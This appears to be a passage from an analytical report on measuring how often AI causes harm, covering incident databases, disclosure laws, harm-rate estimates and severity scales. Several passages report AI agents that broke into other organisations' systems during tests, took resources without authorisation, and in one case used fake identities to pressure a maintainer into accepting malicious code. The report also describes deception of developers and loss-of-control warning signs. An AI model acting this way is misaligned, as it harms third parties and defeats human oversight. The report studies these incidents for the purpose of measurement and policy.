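- **Scope.** The editor or language model has to decide that the event fits the definition.

The losses multiply across the six filters. If half of all cases passed each filter, one in 64 would reach the database. If one in ten passed each, one in a million would, which happens to be roughly the probability that a harmful chatbot conversation in 2024 was reported. The real pass rates certainly vary more from filter to filter. For conversations that led to no physical injury, detection probably removes most cases before they reach the later filters.

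Most fatal crashes involving driverless cars get recorded, because the wreck is visible, the police write a report, a regulator investigates and journalists cover the crash unprompted. Other dramatic failures with an obvious victim are also likely to be recorded. Jiao and colleagues describe one at a high school near Baltimore, where a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun and armed police handcuffed him. Discrimination cases that reach court have a moderate chance of being recorded, as do incidents connected with terrorism, which governments may keep secret.

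At the other extreme, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, nobody can afford to bring a case, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

Incident databases can also miss very large harms. On 5 August 2024, Japanese and American share prices plunged, and according to the International Monetary Fund, the fall can be linked to algorithmic trading. In *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok report finding no entry for it in the existing incident database. The losses were obvious, so the difficulty was presumably attribution. A market crash has many causes, and it is hard to show what part the algorithms played.

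Very common harms cause a different problem. Nonconsensual sexual deepfakes are now so widespread that Mengesha and colleagues think researchers should use surveys and platform data instead of counting individual incidents. Novel events are also more likely to enter a database. If journalists lose interest as a failure becomes familiar, each case is less likely to be reported, and the count can level off while the harm keeps growing, which makes comparisons between years less reliable.

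Usually only the developer can detect, log and disclose some of the events most relevant to catastrophe, such as an AI agent breaking a rule inside the developer's own systems. Even the developer may miss them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### One incident or thousands?

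Even a complete database would need a rule for what counts as one event. In the self-harm study by Mengesha and colleagues, the trend depends heavily on the unit of counting.

| Unit of the count | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| Individual cases behind those entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching AI Incident Database entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
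| Individual cases among those entries | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Harms that those entries stand for | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |

Six of the 12 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database describe individual people. Three describe safety tests in which testers got chatbots to give dangerous answers. The other three are composite stories, which each report a general pattern. One of these concerns a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and another concerns an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. Those two entries account for almost all the harms in the last row.

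Removing duplicates and composites leaves both databases with threefold growth, from one case to three in one and from two to six in the other. This agreement offers little reassurance because the counts are so small and the databases draw on many of the same news stories.

Most of the OECD's duplicates probably arise because its monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. A death in March, the resulting lawsuit in June and a settlement the following January could therefore become three incidents, although the software compares new events with old ones and merges some of them. Editors of the AI Incident Database would attach all three stories to one entry. But they also allow an entry for a whole campaign, such as a series of deepfake scams, alongside entries for individual scams within it, so adding up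 entries can count the same harm twice.

The right unit to count depends on what an analyst wants to estimate. Suppose a faulty update makes a chatbot give dangerous advice in 10,000 conversations. An analyst would count all 10,000 conversations to estimate the total harm, but only one update to estimate how often companies release faulty ones. The nuclear models assume that false alarms arise independently, whereas these conversations all involve the same faulty software. Treating them as independent would make an estimate look far more precise than it is.

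Estimating the probability of catastrophe mostly requires the number of distinct failures and some measure of how bad each one was. Atherton and McGregor's guide partly helps by defining a variant as a separate incident that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms as a known one. An analyst could in principle group the variants and count each group once. The OECD's count has no such grouping by cause.

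### What companies tell investors

Companies know about failures that never reach the press. If they disclosed their failures whether or not the press had covered them, analysts could check those disclosures against news-based records. For example, if companies disclosed 100 incidents and 10 were also in the AI Incident Database, that would suggest a reporting probability of about 10%, at least for incidents of that kind. Comparing two news-based databases doesn't work as well because they are likely to miss the same incidents, which makes both look more complete than they are.

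Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, so their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are an obvious place to look for such a record. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with 1,389 entries in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 or later. They could link 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States, and Alphabet and Meta accounted for more than half of those. They then searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

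The company disclosed the specific incident in four of the 307 cases (1.3%). In three more, it reported a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence without describing the incident. For 278 incidents, the filings contained only general warnings about the same kind of technology or the same kind of harm, and only 84 of those warnings matched both. Chincholikar and Chawla found nothing relevant for the remaining 22. To check their searches, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed and found no missed disclosures.

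The disclosed incidents were mostly ones that had cost the company money or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its driverless-car business, Cruise. Harm to other people had no detectable influence on whether companies disclosed an incident. They disclosed the incident or its legal consequences in two of the 42 severe cases and four of the 215 least severe ones, but with so few disclosures, the study could have missed quite a large difference.

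These findings don't prove that companies hid anything. Every incident in the sample was already public, the companies may have discussed it in a press release or blog post, and Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a company may have had no legal duty to mention it. The study also searched the filings only for incidents already in the database, so it can't measure how many incidents companies disclosed that the database lacks. But with four matches in 307, SEC filings are unlikely to be useful as an independent check on the news.

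Allmendinger and colleagues reached a similar result with a larger sample. Of the 1,901 incidents they matched to companies with filings before and after the event, the companies reported 33, or 1.7%. By their next regular filing, companies had disclosed the general type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as wrong answers or security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole. One of the undisclosed cases was a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

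General warnings have become much more common. Companies had not warned about the relevant type of risk for 68% of the matched incidents in 2022, compared with 26% in the first half of 2026. Investors can learn more about possible failures from these warnings, but the warnings add almost nothing to a count of actual incidents.

Legal liability gives companies a strong reason not to count the harms their products cause. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, points out that if a company kept a careful internal account of how its product hurt someone, an opposing lawyer would ask to see it in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor thinks many companies instead collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and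 bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as a harm.

He recommends that companies have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, so that the lessons reach engineers without adding to the firm's liability. That might well make products safer, but outsiders still couldn't count the incidents. Confidential sharing has a similar drawback. In April 2025, the non-profit MITRE launched a site where companies can report attacks on AI systems in confidence. Companies may share failures there that they would never publish, but the public can't check the totals.

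### What the law makes companies report

A legal duty to report could remove several of the filters, because recording an incident would no longer depend on a journalist's interest. The main laws differ in who has to report, but all of them set a high threshold for reporting.

| Law | Who reports | Events that trigger a report | Events without harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Not included |
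| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, as above | Not included |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems | Theft of or tampering with a model, or loss of control of it, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Only the deception cases |
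| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same as in California | The same as in California |

Deadlines depend on the type of event. Under Article 73, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else. In California, a developer has 15 days to notify the Office of Emergency Services, but only 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's legislators dropped the casualty and damage thresholds from an early version of their bill and adopted California's definition.

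These reports go to officials. European reports go to different authorities depending on the type of system, and according to Mengesha and colleagues, none of those authorities has a mandate to combine the reports or share them with the public. The two American laws don't require public disclosure either. A regulator might therefore have useful data while researchers still rely on newspapers.

California's deception rule is the most relevant to a loss of human control and the only one that clearly covers a precursor. It applies when a model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception doesn't count. The developer has to judge whether the model deceived it and whether the risk rose materially, so two companies could see the same behaviour and only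 one report it.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breach fell below California's reporting threshold because most of the triggers require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the deception rule concerns a developer's own controls rather than an attack on another company. Someone who relied only on California's reports would therefore have no record of the breach.

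A high reporting threshold spares regulators many trivial reports and may suit a law meant for emergency response. But it will probably keep the number of reported incidents at or near zero for years, too low to be much help in estimating probabilities. American nuclear regulators avoid this problem by requiring plant operators to report faults long before a reactor core is in danger.

H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would go further than the state laws. It would define events ranging from vulnerabilities and hazards to accidents and catastrophes, and create a path to federal incident reporting. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over the bill's terms and thresholds, and advises governments to begin with security incidents, because officials and companies have long shared information about software vulnerabilities. A separate federal disclosure process began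 only in October 2026, so it has not yet produced a full year's count.

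## Incident counts checked against measured use and accidents

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. Once a year they also report how many miles the cars drove themselves. Few other kinds of AI have comparable records. Researchers can use this fairly complete count of accidents and measure of exposure to check how well a database built from news stories reflects real accidents.

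### Self-driving cars

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database with California's collision reports for self-driving cars. McGregor, who founded the database, is a co-author of the paper. The database contained 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025, while California's files held 793 collision reports. The 75 incidents were not all Californian collisions, but even if they were, the database would have included fewer than one in ten of those reported.

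The number of entries barely rose and fell with the number of collisions. If the two had moved together, even a small sample could have been useful. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 means that two series rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. The number of entries therefore accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in collisions. Journalists may report a crash late, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, which is still within the range expected by chance.

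Abraham and colleagues then tried a coarser test. When case counts are unreliable, health agencies often sort an outbreak into phases instead of estimating its exact size. The researchers defined six phases for a type of AI incident, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They assigned each month a phase based on how its count compared with the average and whether counts had been rising. They applied the same rules to both series and checked how often the two phases for a month matched.

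The labels agreed in 15.3% of months. Labels handed out at random in the same proportions would have agreed in 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the database was almost no help in identifying the phase of the actual collisions.

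The test is somewhat unfair to the database. It had no entries in 46 of the 85 shared months, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. California had at least one collision every month, so the labels for those 46 months could never agree. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, or a third of the time, when chance would give about a fifth. That is better, but still poor. (The dates that Abraham and colleagues give for the shared period, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74 months, but their percentages work out only with 85.)

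Part of the mismatch also comes from scope. California's files cover only collisions during autonomous testing in the state, while the database includes incidents in other states, incidents involving Tesla cars with a human driver in charge, and a wildfire incident involving the navigation app Waze.

In October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless cars dragged a pedestrian and the company suspended its operations. Cruise and its competitor Waymo account for most of California's reported collisions, and Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. Database entries on self-driving cars rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the press coverage. The rise was small enough to be due to chance, but the entries didn't fall as Cruise's collisions did, and scope doesn't explain the difference.

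Reading the entries instead of counting them would have revealed the suspension. Abraham and colleagues also tried reading them. They set aside the Tesla incidents and looked for events that changed how much companies were driving. They picked Waymo's first Californian incident in February 2016, a June 2022 crash that marked Cruise's expansion in the state, and the October 2023 crash that ended it. The closest breaks in the collision data to the two Cruise events are in December 2021 and August 2023, so their reading was off by six months and two months. They conclude in their conference abstract that expert reading recovers boundaries that the statistics miss.

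That reading is generous, given how small the exercise was. The experts were the researchers themselves, who also had the collision data, and they were working with at most four incidents a month, nearly all from one state. They also assumed that companies don't make their cars more dangerous over time, so that any change in incidents reflects a change in miles driven. This assumption helps date a new deployment, but it presupposes an answer about how dangerous the cars are, which a harm rate is supposed to measure. Abraham and colleagues accept that they found changes in deployment, not in risk.

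Dividing the entries by miles driven doesn't settle the question either. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database recorded 39 incidents while cars drove themselves 23.4 million miles in California, or 1.67 per million miles. The rate drifted down over the period, but a trend at least that strong would occur by chance about 27% of the time.

The answer is clearer where reporting is compulsory. Mengesha and colleagues used the crash reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a federal regulator, requires from operators of driverless cars. There were 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, mostly about property damage. No regulator publishes the national mileage, so they estimated it from an industry association's totals and Waymo's announcements, at about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per million miles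 fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

The weak point is the mileage for 2025, which depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two indications of that share, 49% and 68%. Using only one of them gives a rate of 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles, depending on which is used. The rate falls in both cases, but by very different amounts.

### Chatbots and self-harm

No regulator collects reports of harmful chatbot conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues had to base their suicide and self-harm estimate on partial sources for both exposure and harm.

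Mengesha and colleagues started with the number of people who use ChatGPT each week, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of these users were American. The researchers divided the number of American users by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services to estimate how many Americans used any chatbot each week. The estimate was 34 million at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that percentage to every week and every company's chatbots.

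They used OpenAI's comparisons of its own models to estimate the harm. On their reading, ChatGPT's default model gave a bad response, one that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025. The figure fell to 20% in August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and to 8% from October, after an update.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
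| Conversations in which an American user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.55 |

The reliance on OpenAI's data became a bigger weakness as ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60%. Google had not published a comparable figure for its chatbot, Gemini, by May 2026. Character AI, which is popular with teenagers, offers characters designed to agree with the user, and they could respond much worse than ChatGPT does. If ChatGPT handled two-thirds of the conversations in 2025 and every other chatbot still gave a bad response 60% of the time, the overall rate of bad responses would still have fallen, but to 42% instead of 33%.

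Several other assumptions affect the figures:

- OpenAI published the 0.15% figure once, and the estimate uses it for both years.
- OpenAI tested its models on "challenging" conversations, so responses in ordinary ones may have been better.
- OpenAI gave some results only as charts or relative changes, so Mengesha and colleagues had to infer the percentages.
- A person who has several such conversations in a week counts once, while a conversation that runs over several weeks may count several times.
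- Some users choose a model other than the default, and models can respond worse as a conversation gets longer.

The yearly totals also hide a fall in harm in the second half of 2025. The same inputs give about 31,000 bad conversations a week in January 2024, roughly 150,000 in July 2025 and 29,000 in December 2025. Total harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024, but by the end of 2025 the weekly level was back where it started, even though seven times as many people were using chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise and fall within a period because it compares one period with the next.

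### An index of incidents per unit of use

Insurers would like a measure for generative AI as a whole that is comparable to traffic deaths per mile. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build one in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the analysis and has a commercial interest in AI being insurable.

Their incident index averages four series: the number of AI Incident Database entries about generative AI, the number of lawsuits about it, and two series that combine figures OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their own enforcement, such as accounts banned and child-abuse material reported. The usage index averages the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts twice. Each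 series starts at 1 in 2023 where data for that year exist.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80% in two years.

Trout and colleagues tested this by leaving out one or two series at a time, and the ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. It rose sharply in the version that left out both the database entries and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own figures. They attribute the rise partly to missing data for 2023, which is plausible. But the fall still depends on including at least one series that journalists or lawyers helped produce.

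Trout and colleagues could compare incidents and use within a single company only for OpenAI, and only from 2024 to 2025. OpenAI's enforcement figures grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of enforcement to messages fell by only 12.5%. They suggest that OpenAI had become better at finding violations, which would hide some of the improvement. If so, the enforcement figures measure the company's effort as well as users' behaviour.

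They concede many other biases. Public interest in AI increases the number of database entries and familiarity with its failures reduces it, but they suspect that growing under-reporting is by far the stronger effect, which would exaggerate the fall in the ratio. A fivefold drop in the reporting probability would produce the same 80% fall without any improvement in safety. The companies' figures also mix harm that happened with harm the companies prevented. The usage index has problems too, because newer models process far more text to answer the same question, and Google's total includes the AI it builds into ordinary searches.

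Trout and colleagues have only three yearly data points, so they describe their result as directional and don't claim to have measured how risky AI is. Their ratio also gives every incident equal weight, although they think the largest losses are growing. The 80% figure deserves little confidence, but the direction agrees with the estimates for driverless cars and self-harm, where the harm rate fell by more than 40% in a year.

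### Deepfakes, scams and cyberattacks

Nobody has a register of deepfake incidents or a count of the people who make deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 to September 2025. As a substitute for exposure, they used the number of stars that eight deepfake programs had on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is roughly a bookmark, and they halved its weight every two years. They then predicted the number of incidents each month from the stars, the volume of Google searches for "deepfake" and a trend over time, and measured how far the actual number exceeded the prediction.

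Abraham and colleagues found one lasting shift, in March 2022. For the next 43 months, the excess averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean. The raw count didn't surge until 2023, so on this analysis the risk rose about a year earlier. They consider the result robust because a single lasting rise appeared under most settings they tried. The date was less stable and moved back to September 2021 in one check.

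The bigger problem is the denominator, the number of stars. From February to September 2025 the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. Yet in a more detailed version of the analysis the excess was close to average, because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less harmful relative to their use or the number of stars had just grown faster than the number of incidents. Star counts can't settle this because they don't measure how many deepfakes people made or how many victims they targeted, so the analysis can't give a rate of harm, though it may show when a change occurred.

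Mengesha and colleagues studied deepfake investment scams against Americans and declined to say whether the harm rate was rising or falling. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but that was the first year the FBI reported on AI separately, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Older surveys suggest that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation. Nobody knows how many scam attempts people receive, so even a perfect count of victims wouldn't show whether the average attempt had become more dangerous.

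Mengesha and colleagues reached the same conclusion about AI-assisted cyberattacks against financial companies with at least 1,000 employees. Their main source was the yearly report on data breaches by Verizon, an American telecoms company. Between the years ending October 2024 and October 2025, recorded breaches at these large companies fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attributed the fall to noise and changes in who supplies data to Verizon. The size of the company was unknown in most of the sector's cases, and no source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

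The exposure was even harder to estimate, because it should include failed attacks, and companies probably deal with most of those internally. Nearly all the incidents that Verizon recorded at large financial companies were successful breaches (87% in the first year and 96% in the second), probably because failed attacks went unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues could roughly estimate the number of such companies, at 1,500 to 2,500, but that number hardly changes from year to year, even when the number of attacks on each company does.

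American police have wrongly arrested people after facial-recognition software misidentified them. The American Civil Liberties Union has documented ten such arrests through 2024, but nobody keeps a full count of the searches, most of which state and local police run. Mengesha and colleagues therefore couldn't classify this harm, just as they couldn't classify deliberate misuse.

### Trends and levels

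Driverless-car crashes are the only harm among these cases whose rate anyone can now estimate reasonably reliably. Reliable estimates could become possible for chatbot harms, because companies hold records of conversations and can test how their models respond, but the existing estimate relies on what one company chose to publish. Reliable estimates for harms from deliberate attacks are much further off.

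Even for crashes, the rate depends on who records them. Abraham and colleagues compare their 1.67 database incidents per million miles for driverless cars with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, and warn readers to be careful with the comparison. The federal reports give 5.4 per million miles for driverless cars in 2025. Neither driverless figure can be compared fairly with the human one. The first, which makes driverless cars look slightly safer than human drivers, divides incidents from several states by California's miles alone. The second, which makes them look much more dangerous, includes minor collisions that a human driver might never report to the police.

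The change in a rate can be more reliable than the rate itself, because a constant reporting probability cancels out, as do other constant errors. If the true share of users who show signs of suicidal intent were 0.05% instead of 0.15%, there would have been about 1.3 million bad conversations in 2025 instead of 4 million. But the 2024 figure would also shrink to a third, so the harm would still have grown 1.7-fold. Mengesha and colleagues may be too cautious about their trend, because their uncertainty model varies harm and exposure independently, even though they calculated the harm from the exposure and many errors would affect both equally.

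The reporting probability of a news-based database doesn't seem to be constant. Matching entries on self-harm in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve, while the number of relevant conversations tripled. An analyst who assumed a constant reporting probability would conclude that the harm rate had doubled, but it nearly halved according to the estimate from OpenAI's figures. If the database counts and that estimate are both right, the reporting probability rose about 3.6-fold, from one in 1.2 million to one in 330,000. If the same analyst counted only individual cases, which rose from two to six, they would find no change in the harm rate. These ratios are rough because there are so few entries, but the change in reporting appears to be larger than the change in safety that the analyst wants to detect.

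Compulsory reports are more likely to have a stable bias, because the same rules apply whether or not journalists are interested, so they are the better source for trends as well as levels. But a trend can only revise an existing estimate of catastrophe. If someone has good reason to think that ten precursors occur each year and then learns that the rate has halved, the estimate falls to five. If the starting number could be anything from ten to 10,000, halving it leaves a range from five to 5,000.

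## Severity scales and extrapolation to rare, large losses

Extrapolating from recorded AI incidents to a disaster larger than any so far requires measuring every incident's severity in the same way. AI researchers have built several severity scales, but these rank different things and none is standard.

### Three AI scales

Reviewers for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) rated 100 entries in the AI Incident Database on a scale from Negligible to Critical. According to the database's *CSETv0*, Moderate harm includes injuries, Severe harm includes a small number of deaths, and Critical harm includes many deaths. Each level also has equivalents for damage to property, politics and civil liberties. The definitions from Minor upwards include harm that nearly happened. A crash that kills two people and a crash that two people narrowly escape are therefore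 both Severe, so anyone estimating how often AI kills people has to separate them. A second label marks near misses, but the reviewers often couldn't tell whether it applied.

Two people independently rated the severity of each of the 100 incidents. They rated 46 Negligible, 19 Minor, 12 Moderate and 6 Severe, and left 16 unclear, so at most one can have been Critical. Eight of the incidents involved a death, so even with two raters, at least one fatal incident was rated below Severe or left unclear. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a later framework, leaves severity to future versions.

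Simon Mylius, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, added numerical ratings to CSET's categories and used a language model to assign them. According to his *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), the model first lists the harms described in the reports about an incident. In a separate step, it rates each type of harm from 1 to 5 using only that list, because commentary in the original reports had led it to misclassify incidents. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* now covers 13 types of harm, including psychological harm.

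MIT FutureTech, a research group, published cut-offs for a closely related scale that it used in a survey of experts:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
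| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The financial scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion. Its levels are also so wide that a one-point rating error can change the implied loss by a factor of 100. Mylius estimated from spot checks that the model's ratings may differ from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The tracker's current maintainers report that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but they haven't yet published the study.

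Rating errors distort the counts most at the top of the scale, where there are few incidents. Suppose a database holds 200 incidents that belong at level 3 and 10 that belong at level 4. If the model rates a tenth of the level 3 incidents as level 4, the database gains 20 false level 4 incidents, twice the number of real ones.

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ranks the evidence that people are losing control of AI on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. It lists seven warning signs, such as deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. At Level 0 nobody has observed any of these signs, and at Level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses. Level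 4 involves widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm, and at Level 5 control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures don't work. In the institute's *Q&A* (2026), one author explains that the move from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and a British government institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by both companies' agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places these incidents at Level 2, because they affected real systems and all involved agents acquiring resources without authorisation. Each level describes a whole body of evidence, so the same incidents could become part of a Level 3 pattern if enough similar ones followed. An analyst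 therefore can't use the levels to count how many events of each size occur in a year.

Other researchers have proposed their own degrees of loss of control. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that policymakers have no shared understanding of the term.

### One incident on all three

The British case shows how far the scales can diverge. During a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The testers found no evidence of harm.

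| Scale | What it ranks | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Harm done or nearly done | Anywhere from Minor to Severe | Depends on what the code would have done to the project's users |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Harm done | 1, Negligible | No evidence of harm |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Evidence of lost control | Level 2 | The think tank's own rating |

The first two ratings follow from the published definitions. The third is debatable, because the definition of Level 4 includes three or more warning signs in a single case, and the Institute for Security and Technology identifies three here: unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation. The Institute evidently doesn't consider three warning signs enough without the definition's other features, such as widespread incidents or measurable harm, but it doesn't explain in the published summary how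 to combine them.

### When is an event catastrophic?

The nuclear industry uses a common scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, for both small faults and the worst accidents in its history. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger describe its seven levels in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2018). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island was a 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were both 7s.

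The top of the MIT scale is much further from the worst case. A million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population, while a catastrophe in the sense used here would kill a large share of it. The financial threshold is lower still. Trout and colleagues put American losses at about $150 billion in today's money from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and about $20 trillion from COVID-19. Both would count as Catastrophic by their cost, but neither came close to ending human control of the future. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer virtually no cover for losses above $50 billion.

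These differences affect what a quoted probability means. MIT FutureTech asked experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at each level of severity between 2025 and 2030. An expert could reasonably give the top level a high probability while thinking human extinction very unlikely.

### Ten incidents and an escalation test

Officials also need severity ratings to decide which incidents require an urgent response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination and applies them to ten documented cases.

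The criteria form a flowchart. An assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military systems. Three kinds of event then trigger escalation even before any harm occurs: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model, and a developer losing control of its model. For other events, the assessor groups the incident with any earlier ones that had the same cause, then checks whether the harm reaches level 4 or 5. The remaining criteria concern spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

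| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage by a group with links to China; mass production of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian websites that fed disinformation into chatbots' training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
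| Discard | An alleged poison plot in India in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI; reported use of AI by the Israeli military to choose targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked well for sudden events that were severe in themselves, such as the espionage, but poorly where many small harms added up. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues suggest that each image might rate a 2 or 3, while millions together would rate a 4 or 5. But when they compared the deepfakes and the psychological harm with the scale's numerical descriptions, neither reached level 4 in any category. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining scores across categories.

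The study nevertheless records both cases as passing the severity check, which requires at least a 4. The assessors seem to have decided these two results by judgement, and another team might have decided differently. The MIT tracker's new category for psychological harm may close part of the gap.

Security researchers got into the exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at 2 or 3 and the potential harm at 4 or 5. The incident met the near-miss criterion, but an incident database that recorded only actual harm would rate it well below its potential severity.

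Psychological harm from chatbots has no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call it a standing condition and propose that regulators treat it as banks treat fraud, by setting a normal level of loss and responding when the level changes abnormally. That seems sensible for regulation, but it doesn't measure how large the harm is. Any estimate of how common enormous events are would depend on whether a record lists this harm as thousands of small events or as one enormous event.

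The test covered only ten incidents, too few to show what share of serious cases the criteria would miss. The team that designed the criteria also applied them, and there was no independent list of incidents that deserved escalation.

### Extending a curve

Analysts can avoid many of these problems by measuring severity in money or deaths. For each size x, they count N(x), the number of events per year that are at least that large. A common model for such counts is a power law:

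N(x) = N₀ (x/x₀)^(−a)

Here x₀ is a chosen starting size, N₀ is the yearly number of events above it, and a is the tail exponent, which determines how fast events become rarer as they get larger. A tenfold increase in size divides the count by 5 if a is 0.7, by 10 if a is 1 and by 32 if a is 1.5. The curve is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend.

Suppose that AI causes 100 losses a year above $1 million. The formula then gives these yearly numbers:

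| Losses above | a = 0.7 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| $10 million | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| $100 million | 4 | 1 | 0.1 |
| $1 billion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| $100 billion | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.000003 |

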